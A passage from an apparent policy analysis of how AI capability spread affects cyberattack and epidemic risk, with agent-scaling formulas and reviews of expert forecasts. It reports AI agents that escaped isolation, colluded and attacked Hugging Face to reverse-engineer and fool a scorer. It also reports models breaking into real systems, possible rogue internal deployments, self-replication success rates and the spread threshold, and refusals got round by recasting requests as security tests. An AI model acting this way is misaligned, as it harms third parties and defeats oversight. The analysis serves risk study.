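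In the PHP2Shell case, the flaws were still there six months after selected defenders first got Mythos Preview, perhaps because nobody had used it to examine PHP. Calif and Wiz then found them with newer models, and within days suspected state hackers were using them. Both teams had the models and good intentions that a defender-first policy requires, but defenders lost their advantage through a forum post, a video and a fix published six hours too soon. Keeping Mythos Preview from attackers gave no protection against these flaws once others had found and leaked them.

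Anthropic and its competitors could keep giving defenders first use of each new model. Defenders would then always be one model ahead, which is worth more than a single head start. But with every model they would also face a new deadline, set by how long open-weight models take to catch up. With a lag of five months, attackers would get each new model's abilities about 150 days after defenders did. At the pace Bitsight measured, with half of all cases resolved in 175 days, fewer than half of the affected organisations would by then have dealt with the flaws exposed in the previous round. Servers still running PHP 8.1 or older would not get an official fix at all.

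## Attacks carried out by autonomous agents

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running commands on a computer, and work for hours without a person's involvement. The formulas so far count people and groups. That made sense when an attacker, such as someone writing a worm in 2000, could work on only a few things at a time. Today one person with enough computing power can run hundreds of agents, so harm may grow with the number of agents rather than the number of people running them.

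### Counting agents as well as people

Let a(t) be the average number of agents that each capable actor runs in month t. The number of *agent-months* before the defence date is the area under N(t)a(t), which is aM if a stays constant. In the worked example, M is 28,800, so there are 28,800 agent-months if each actor always runs one agent. If the number of agents per actor doubles every six months, from one to 16 over the 24 months, there are about 220,000. Harm proportional to agent-months is then nearly eight times as great, although no additional actors have gained the capability.

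For this kind of harm, halving the number of actors prevents as much as halving the number of agents each one runs. But actors differ enormously in what they can afford. Suppose that 990 small-time criminals run ten agents each and ten rich groups run 5,000 each. Keeping the model from half of the small-time criminals removes 8 per cent of the agents. If companies that rent out computers limited every customer to 500 agents, 75 per cent would go. (A state agency could probably get round the limit by using its own machines or many false names.)

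Limiting computing power is also more effective when attackers are short of it. If criminals can find only enough machines to run 10,000 agents in total, keeping the model from half the criminals frees machines for the other half, and 10,000 agents still run. Restricting access to the model is more effective when machines are plentiful and a good enough model is hard to get.

With a first-attacker harm, somebody still has to decide to attack. Let w be the chance per month that a capable actor makes an attempt, and let s be the chance that any one agent succeeds. If the actor runs k agents and they succeed or fail independently, the attack rate is

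q = w(1 − (1 − s)^k).

If s is 1 per cent, an attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time with one agent, 63 per cent of the time with 100 agents, and almost always with 1,000. Halving the attacker's computing power lowers the chance of success to about 40 per cent for an attacker with 100 agents, but only to 99 per cent for one with 1,000. q cannot exceed w, however large k becomes, because more computers do not make more people want to attack.

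The formula overstates the attacker's chances, since agents that run on the same model tend to fail in the same way. It also fits hacking much better than biology, where a thousand agents would still have to wait for someone to do the laboratory work.

### People who direct agents

In September 2025 a group used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attempt to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine* notes that people did very little of the work and that only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic could detect and disrupt the campaign because the agents ran on its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company could have noticed.

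Six months later this was still unusual. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, mostly describes attackers who used AI to write phishing messages, translate, summarise stolen data and debug malicious code, while people chose the targets and decided what to deploy.

By October agents were working on a much larger scale. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes an operation carried out shortly before Black October by Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that steals data. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which several agents carry out an intrusion with little human input. It had taken over the identity of a ConnectWise backup application that many companies had connected to their Microsoft 365 accounts. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise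 breach* (2026), the agents made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and reached the accounts of more than 2,250 customers. In several cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data.

In the days before the breach, between 10 and 14 October, the same infrastructure made more than 151,000 attempts to log in to 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed. Speed alone was not enough; the group needed the supplier's identity, which the agents then made much more useful. Limiting Storm-0940's computing power might have slowed the operation, but better security at the supplier would probably have prevented most of it.

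*China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that agents "can work around the clock, on weekends, and on holidays". In November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the ARTEX framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, and found that they used it to speed up work they were already doing. In terms of the formula, ARTEX has mainly raised the number of agents per actor, and there is less sign that it has created new actors.

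The operator behind a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions also used ARTEX, but for money. IntelFusions reports that this operator ran it alongside coding agents from several American companies. A DeepSeek model made the first pass at each target, and a GLM model then checked its work for gaps. The targets mentioned in two months of records were in 19 countries and territories. Because the operator used so many models, withholding any one of them would have made little difference.

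Ransomware criminals have been more cautious. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who worked with affiliates of two gangs, INC and The Gentlemen, and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. Agents carried out the intrusions, but a person wrote the instructions for each victim and reviewed every step. The agents used commercial models hosted on other companies' servers. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it as an authorised security test.

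LockBit's affiliates had each prepared about 36 attacks on average, mostly before agents could do this work, so 62 targets is not an extraordinary number. Human review is one likely reason the number was not higher, because someone who can supervise only ten agents gains nothing from being able to run a thousand. Criminals could drop the review, but they have some reason to keep it, since a careless agent can expose an operation that took months to build, and the operator's own logs recorded mixed results against companies' security software. As long as a person approves each step, the number of people carrying out attacks remains a fair guide to the amount of harm.

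### Agents that exceed their instructions

Somebody deliberately started each of those attacks. But in July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

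Because of a mistake in the test, many of these agents had received impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, which OpenAI's scorer did not do. Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

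The agents were far from independent. One of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter account by one of the investigators, adds that after one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. The formula for independent actors would treat 700 agents as 700 separate chances of a small attack. What happened was one attack that grew as agents joined, so ten times as many agents might have meant a much larger attack instead of ten times as many. (METR relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and describes those agents as often unreliable.)

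#### Anthropic's four incidents

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations during hacking tests built by an outside company. In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Every agent worked alone. Anthropic found no sign that any of them tried to hide what it had done or had a goal beyond the exercise.

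In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

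In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three of the incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. But by September it attributed them partly to recklessness and biased reading of the evidence.

Those three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. At that rate, a million similar runs would include more than forty break-ins. The rate is also a poor guide to how these models behave once they are in such a situation. When Anthropic recreated one, a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside its limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The break-ins were rare mainly because the models were seldom in that situation. Ordinary users seldom ask Claude to attack anything,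 and the public versions have filters that Anthropic had switched off for the tests.

For harm that agents cause by themselves, the relevant number is how many agents are running, including those run by people with no bad intentions. If each agent has a chance r per month of causing a serious incident, the expected number of incidents is r multiplied by the total agent-months. Screening customers for criminals does not reduce that number. Available computing power limits it by capping how many agents can run, and better training reduces it by lowering r for every agent.

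### When one release would be enough

None of these incidents had a first-attacker structure, because each left plenty for later attacks to damage. An agent that copied itself onto new computers faster than people could shut the copies down might have that structure. Once one person had released it, keeping the same model from a thousand others would achieve very little.

METR described this danger in 2024 as *rogue replication*, in which agents acquire their own resources and evade attempts to shut them down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research report by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), recounts how developers took it seriously at the time but have since given it less weight in their rules. Anthropic's safety policy first listed autonomous replication as a reason to impose stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and in 2026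 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects whether a model can be released.

#### Tests of self-replication

Early tests mostly examined the parts of the process separately. RepliBench (2025) had 20 groups of tasks, covering steps such as obtaining computers and copying a model. In 15 of the groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than half the tasks at least once in ten tries. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) graded a model's ability to copy itself separately from the copy's ability to persist on different systems. The distinction matters because copying does not make one release enough if defenders can easily remove the copies.

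Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence by telling an agent to break into a second computer, copy a complete open-weight model onto it and start the copy running. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests, and they left out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
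| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. In one run, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread without human intervention to the United States, Finland and India, with each copy breaking into the next machine.

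These machines were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. Each agent also knew the address of its next target. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a model can install itself after a break-in than of whether it could find and enter well-run servers. But all these models were at least seven months old by December 2026, and success rates had risen very quickly from one generation to the next.

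#### The threshold for growth

Let R be the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. R works like k in the earlier calculation of imitation, where k is the number of attacks that each attack inspires. If R is below 1, the population dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) copies, and ten releases do about ten times the harm of one. If R is above 1, the population can keep growing from a single release until it runs out of machines or defenders improve.

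A release can die out even when R is above the threshold, because the first copies may all fail by chance. If copies arise at random, a single release takes hold about 18 per cent of the time when R is 1.1 and 80 per cent of the time when R is 2. So limiting the number of releases still helps when R is just above the threshold, but when R is well above it, the first or second release is likely to take hold.

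Air and colleagues found that copying takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy would make 240 attempts in ten days. With a success rate of one in three, it would produce 80 new copies if every target were as weak and as well equipped as those in the test. R therefore exceeds 1 if more than one target in 80 is suitable. The table shows the same calculation for faster detection and for the 6 per cent success rate that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had by its third machine in a chain.

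| Success rate on a suitable target | Time to detection | Share of targets that must be suitable for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10 days | 1 in 80 |
| 33% | 1 day | 1 in 8 |
| 6% | 10 days | 1 in 14 |
| 6% | 1 day | about 7 in 10 |

Nobody has measured the share of servers that are suitable targets, but it is probably far below one in 80 for an agent that tries servers at random. A target needs both a flaw the agent can exploit and a powerful graphics processor, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory. An agent that searched for them efficiently would change the result more than one that was better at breaking in.

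### Money, computing power and detection

An agent could rent machines instead of stealing them. The smaller Qwen models run on a single graphics processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year to stay running. A competent fraudster makes more than that, but agents also need accounts, and accounts often require payment or proof of identity. During its break-in, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, and tried and failed to get the money for one. It got around this by finding a free email service that didn't require a number.

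The best models need far more hardware than the small ones in these tests, so a self-copying agent has to be either small enough to run on many computers or capable enough to break into well-defended ones. This trade-off is easing. Air and colleagues point out that both of the smaller models that succeeded would already fit on the best consumer graphics cards, which would add gaming computers to the possible targets.

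Defenders could in principle detect an agent copying itself, because it has to move a very large file and then keep a processor busy, but companies that work with AI routinely do both. The agents in the tests also used varied methods, so no single pattern would have caught them all. Faster detection helps a great deal even if it catches only some copies. When R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 0.9, a release leads to ten copies on average, and lowering R to 0.8 reduces that to five.

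Exact copies also share the same weaknesses. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agents that copy their weights exactly from models that write the code and training material for their successors. Only the second method, which is imperfect, allows evolution by natural selection, which could favour models that are harder to detect. The experiments on building successors use models with at most 1.2 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than those that can hack, so such evolution remains a distant concern.

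An agent would also have to try to copy itself. Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. In another test that Air and colleagues cite, over half of the models tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service. Making copies is a fairly natural way to keep a service running, so these attempts are weak evidence that models generally tend to copy themselves. But a state or a criminal could instruct an agent to spread, as Air and colleagues did.

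A population of agents that nobody could remove would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. The makers of the Conficker worm, for example, never used the infected computers for a major attack. Agents that ran on stolen computing power and committed fraud to pay for more would do continuing damage that grew with their number. A single release would be enough to start the damage, but most of it would come later, which would leave time to respond.

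#### Agents inside an AI company

Agents that already run inside an AI company avoid many of these limits, because the company pays for the computers and expects them to be busy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, meaning groups of agents that run without the company's permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the motive to training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem.

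The Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the attack. Keeping that model from the public could not have prevented the attack, because the agents were already running at OpenAI.

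## What expert forecasts imply about each structure

History, laboratory trials and the events of 2026 leave it very uncertain how many people would attack if AI made them able to. Several research groups have addressed this question by surveying specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The surveys seldom cover attack rates, but some cover the chance of at least one disaster, others cover total damage, and one about computer worms covers both, so its answers can be compared with the two structures.

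### A survey about worms

Halstead and Righetti, whose work on WannaCry and NotPetya was discussed earlier, also surveyed forecasters on what AI would add to the danger. They focused on *elite exploits*, such as EternalBlue. These work without the victim clicking anything, let the attacker run code remotely with at least an administrator's powers, and affect software on over 10 million machines.

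Respondents had to imagine a study at the end of 2025 finding that the best AI models let 25 per cent of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. By default, they also had to assume that these models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts replied, though two of the experts answered a shorter version of the survey. In the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts replied. The researchers chose experts they could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. The "median expert" is therefore the median of a very small, unrepresentative group.

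#### Capability, willingness and damage

The study's risk model sorts attackers into five classes. *Capability* is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a class could build a data-destroying worm within a year. *Willingness* is the chance that at least one member would release such a worm if able. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance that the class attacks. The chance that at least one class attacks is one minus the product of (1 − p) across the five classes. Multiplying that chance by the damage from one worm, between $1 billion and $150 billion, gives the expected loss.

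The second wave produced these medians for a world without further AI progress, with experts first and superforecasters second:

| Attackers | Estimated number | At least one is willing | Can write an elite exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | about 1 million | 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% / 99% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Groups of about ten | 100 to 1,000 | 60% / 90% | 1% / 25% |
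| States such as North Korea | 10 to 50 | 57% / 18% | 27% / 70% |
| The most capable states | about 5 | 35% / 5% | 94% / 95% |

Respondents thus thought the people most likely to release a worm can't write the exploit, and the states that can write it are much less likely to release one. AI that supplied the exploit would add risk mainly by enabling people who are willing to release a worm but can't build one themselves.

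The willingness figures also imply an attack rate. If there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, an 85 per cent chance that at least one is willing in a given year implies a rate of between one in 63,000 and one in 630,000 per actor-month. That is higher than the rough historical rate of at most one in 1.1 million for worm writers around 2000. The comparison is loose because willing people may still fail, and because experts who answer 85 or 99 per cent may just mean "almost certainly".

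Halstead and Righetti modelled only the first major worm. They left out later worms, which they did not consider harmless, because a first attack could either improve security or inspire imitators, and they found those effects too hard to model. They also noted that AI companies' safety policies are meant to prevent disasters that happen too suddenly for society to respond.

The model cannot show what slower spread would achieve, because it has no separate term for the number of capable actors. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that including such a term might have been better. The model also assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability, so a capability of 25 per cent means a one in four chance that every professional can build a worm. With a willingness of 99 per cent, the chance of an attack is about 25 per cent. If instead a quarter of the professionals can build one, and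 they are as likely to be willing as the rest, the chance is 68 per cent. Halving the 25 per cent lowers the chance of an attack to 12 per cent in the first case, but only to 44 per cent in the second.

### One large worm or all worms together

In the first wave, Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents directly for the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, and for the expected damage from all data-destroying worms that year. The chance is the measure that matters for a first-attacker harm, and the expected damage is the one that matters for a per-actor harm.

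| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, with AI uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the baseline chance | 3.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Expected total damage, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected total damage, with AI uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Total damage rose about 4.5-fold for the median expert and 3.3-fold for the median superforecaster, slightly more than the probabilities did. The formulas predict this because the chance of at least one attack grows more slowly than the expected number of attacks. For experts, the expected number rises 4.2-fold, from 0.12 at the implied baseline chance of about 12 per cent to 0.53 at a 41 per cent chance. For superforecasters, it rises 3.2-fold.

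So the answers fit a model in which worms arrive independently and each one adds damage. If respondents had thought that only the first worm counted, the experts' expected damage should have risen 3.5-fold, like the probability. But eight experts are far too few to distinguish a 3.5-fold rise from a 4.5-fold one, and for superforecasters the two predictions are almost the same.

The forecasts are more useful for estimating what slower spread would be worth. Suppose the risk and damage AI adds are proportional to the number of newly capable hackers, and a restriction halves that number. The median expert's chance of a $10 billion worm then falls from 41 to 28 per cent, and expected total damage falls from $67 billion to $41 billion. For the median superforecaster, the chance falls from 15 to 10 per cent and the damage from $33 billion to about $22 billion. The restriction is well worth having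 on either measure, because neither group expected so many attackers that a disaster was nearly certain.

#### Why the totals are probably too high

Halstead and Righetti find the survey's baseline totals implausible. Only two data-destroying worms since 2009 have caused at least $1 billion of damage, and their combined cost averages roughly $1 billion a year. The baseline totals are ten to fifteen times that. Smaller worms could not easily make up the difference, because worms spread exponentially and the largest should account for most of the damage.

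The respondents' own answers also support this. If worms above $10 billion cause nearly all the damage, the median expert's baseline implies about $120 billion per worm, and the median superforecaster's implies nearly $200 billion. Halstead and Righetti take about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today. The high totals may come partly from very unlikely outcomes. Both groups put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at roughly one in a thousand, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected total.

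The proportional increase from AI may be more reliable than the totals, because an error that inflates both scenarios by the same factor cancels out of the ratio, though it still inflates the difference in dollars. The direct answers put the added damage at $23 billion to $52 billion a year, while the risk model puts it at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion for the first worm. I would not be surprised by either, but the lower range fits the record of past worms better.

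The model's inputs also have problems. Multiplying the second-wave medians, including those for the other steps in building a worm, gives a baseline chance of 38 per cent a year for experts and 26 per cent for superforecasters. Their direct answers were lower, at about 12 and 5 per cent, partly because the direct question covered only worms causing more than $10 billion in damage. But even worms causing more than $1 billion have appeared at a rate of only about 13 per cent a year since 2009. Most of the experts' 38 per cent comes from the most capable states, and the median estimate of those states' willingness, 35 per cent, is based on four people's answers.

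### Safeguards and a four-month head start

Halstead and Righetti asked how two policies would change the risk, compared with letting everyone download the model without safeguards. Under the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and defends it against attempts to get around the refusals. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, but individual estimates of the reduction varied widely.

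Respondents expected the safeguards to stop mainly hobbyists and individual professionals. Many worried that a more sophisticated group would steal the model, strip out its protections and sell exploits as a service. The group's customers would then become capable too, so the restriction would no longer keep out even amateurs. Some also pointed out that a company can spot suspicious patterns of use but can't easily tell a criminal from a legitimate security researcher.

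The second policy gives an unrestricted version to Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted bug-hunting organisations for four months, after which anyone can download it. Respondents again expected this to reduce risk somewhat. But several doubted that four months was long enough, because defenders have so much software to protect and so many flaws to fix. Others argued that the public release would undo much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model for as long as they liked.

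That last objection seems too strong for flaws that users have already patched. It applies better to software that is written, or found to be faulty, after the head start ends. Whether four months is enough depends on which defence has to be ready. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of users install patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months. Four months could cover that if defenders found and fixed the worst flaws in the first few weeks. But Halstead and Righetti expect defenders to gain more from checking new software with AI before selling it, which would begin to help only 6 to 12 months after the tools appear. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began after the survey closed, had many more participants and gave them nearly five months.

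The survey's time frame may also make a head start look better than it is, because respondents forecast damage only for 2026. If everyone gets the model in May instead of January, a third of the year's actor-months disappear even if defenders do nothing, and more than a third if the number of capable hackers is growing. We can't tell from a one-year forecast whether the head start prevents attacks or delays them until the following year. That distinction matters most for a catastrophe that attackers would cause soon after release.

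### Forecasts about epidemics

The largest survey on biology comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also helped to run the survey about worms. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate then fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their best models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law also required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen both customers and orders.

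At probabilities this low, slower spread is worth nearly the same under both structures. Even at 1.5 per cent a year, the chance that two or more groups would succeed in the same year is about one in 9,000.

#### How many capable people the answers assume

In the survey tied to Active Site's laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked how the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 would change if more novices succeeded in a later trial. An outbreak counted, whether deliberate or accidental, if it killed at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks in the later trial, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if half did.

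These answers lie almost on a straight line. Each additional percentage point of successful novices adds a little over 0.02 percentage points of risk. Extending the line to zero successful novices leaves a risk of 0.2 per cent, which presumably comes from laboratory accidents, trained scientists and states. Most of the original risk therefore did not come from novices, which is why a fivefold increase in their success only about doubles the forecast.

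The line does not flatten at the top, so respondents were not expecting so many attackers that additional ones made no difference. They also did not seem to expect every successful novice to be dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk a year. At the rough historical attack rate for biologists, one in 30 million per month, about 24,000 newly capable people would produce that much risk. That is far fewer than half of all non-experts, which would be many millions of people.

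Forecasters must therefore have assumed that most people who could make influenza in a laboratory would still be unable to start an epidemic, or that newcomers would attack much less often than biologists have. Both assumptions are somewhat reasonable. The historical rate is based on the anthrax letters, and causing 100,000 deaths would be far harder. But I argued earlier that newcomers would probably attack more often than trained biologists, so the steps between making the virus and starting an epidemic would have to stop nearly all of them.

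*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study published by the research centre GovAI, estimates how much risk rises when AI makes more people capable of an attack. In its scenario, AI enables an additional 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the study gave similar median estimates, though with high uncertainty.

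That is about 0.085 percentage points of risk for each percentage point of graduates, four times the slope in Parry and colleagues' survey. The help with planning may explain much of the difference, because it removes one of the steps at which a novice with laboratory skills would otherwise fail. If the added risk is proportional to the number of newly capable graduates, halving that number would reduce expected deaths by about 6,000 a year.

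#### What the mitigations would have to do

In the influenza scenario, the two safeguards remove nearly 90% of the risk that AI adds. Biologists were evidently more optimistic about restrictions than the respondents in the worm survey. One likely reason is that an attacker who gets past an AI company's safeguards still has to buy DNA, whereas a hacker with a working exploit doesn't need a comparable supplier.

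This result is therefore only partly about slowing the spread of AI. Screening DNA orders lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, including attempts by people who have never used AI. The forecast also assumed that governments would require the best models to stay closed. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping the best models closed would protect people only briefly unless the rule also covered the models that followed.

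### What broader surveys measure

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers, a process known as the Delphi method. They gave a 21 per cent chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures, and a 12 per cent chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones. More experts named this risk among their three greatest concerns than any other.

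Converted in the same way as the worm forecasts, the drop from 21 to 12 per cent cuts the expected number of catastrophes by nearly half. But the study didn't specify the measures, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. The category also covers both pathogens made by terrorists and autonomous weapons used by armies, and slowing the spread of AI to the public would do little to prevent catastrophes caused by armies.

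Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. One pandemic could meet that definition, and so could years of ordinary crime, so their 21 per cent figure mixes the two structures and can't be separated into them. They also report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the other surveys report medians. Experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with the measures in place, so I suspect some of them spread their probabilities across the whole scale out of caution.

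The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* treats single events and accumulated losses separately. It reports a survey from May and June 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 a single event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Respondents mostly expected cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, so the forecast covers more than misuse. An event could also meet the threshold of 50 deaths and still leave much that later events could destroy.

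The survey measured accumulated losses using cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The difference of $24 billion a year is a rough estimate of how much a later start might reduce losses from per-actor crime in the United States. It is rough because slower progress would also leave defenders with weaker tools, and many victims never report their losses.

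Even in the slow forecast, losses add up to well over $100 billion between 2026 and 2030. An expert in the Delphi study who added up such losses would have had good reason to call catastrophe almost certain, while one who pictured a single attack might have called it very unlikely.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasters have erred in both directions about AI capabilities. Most participants in the 2025 biology survey thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 already matched it in April 2025. Parry and colleagues' respondents, however, overestimated how well novices with AI would do in Active Site's laboratory. The actual result was 5 per cent. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40 per cent, and superforecasters were closest, predicting 16 per cent.

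After learning the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Thirty of the 65 did not change their answer, which is a sensible response to one small trial.

Experts disagreed widely around the medians. In Parry and colleagues' first round, the middle half of forecasts for an outbreak ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. For biology, this disagreement changes the size of the benefit from slower spread, but even 1 per cent a year is low enough that slower spread reduces the risk in proportion to the number of people kept out. In the worm survey, individual estimates of willingness ran from near zero to above 60 per cent for every class of attacker, so keeping half of the newcomers out could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

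Mistakes about dates do less harm to these surveys than one might expect, because most of the questions were conditional. Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected AI to take years to reach the elite-exploit threshold. (The study's summary gives medians of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, and a later section gives 2032 and 2030.) Mythos Preview appeared within months of the last answers, and Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative. A forecast of what would happen if AI reached the threshold could still be right.

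A more serious problem is that respondents imagined conditions unlike those of 2026. They answered when AI was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and before anyone had seen large companies use such a model to repair their own software. Attackers in 2026 also had AI agents that could do much of the remaining work, which the survey's condition did not mention. Better defence should lower the estimates and better agents should raise them, and I see no good way to tell which effect is larger without repeating the survey.

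It is unclear whether the condition has now been met. Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos Preview would meet it, and GLM-5.3 came close to being such a model at the end of August. But nobody has tested whether a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can build an elite exploit with GLM-5.3. The attacks it built on Firefox would not count as elite exploits, because the victim has to visit a web page. Mythos Preview produced an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that had every feature of an elite exploit except reach, since too few machines run FreeBSD.

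If GLM-5.3 did meet the condition, the absence of a $10 billion worm since then is almost no evidence against the forecasts. The chance of three months without one is 88 per cent at the median expert's rate and 96 per cent at the median superforecaster's rate.
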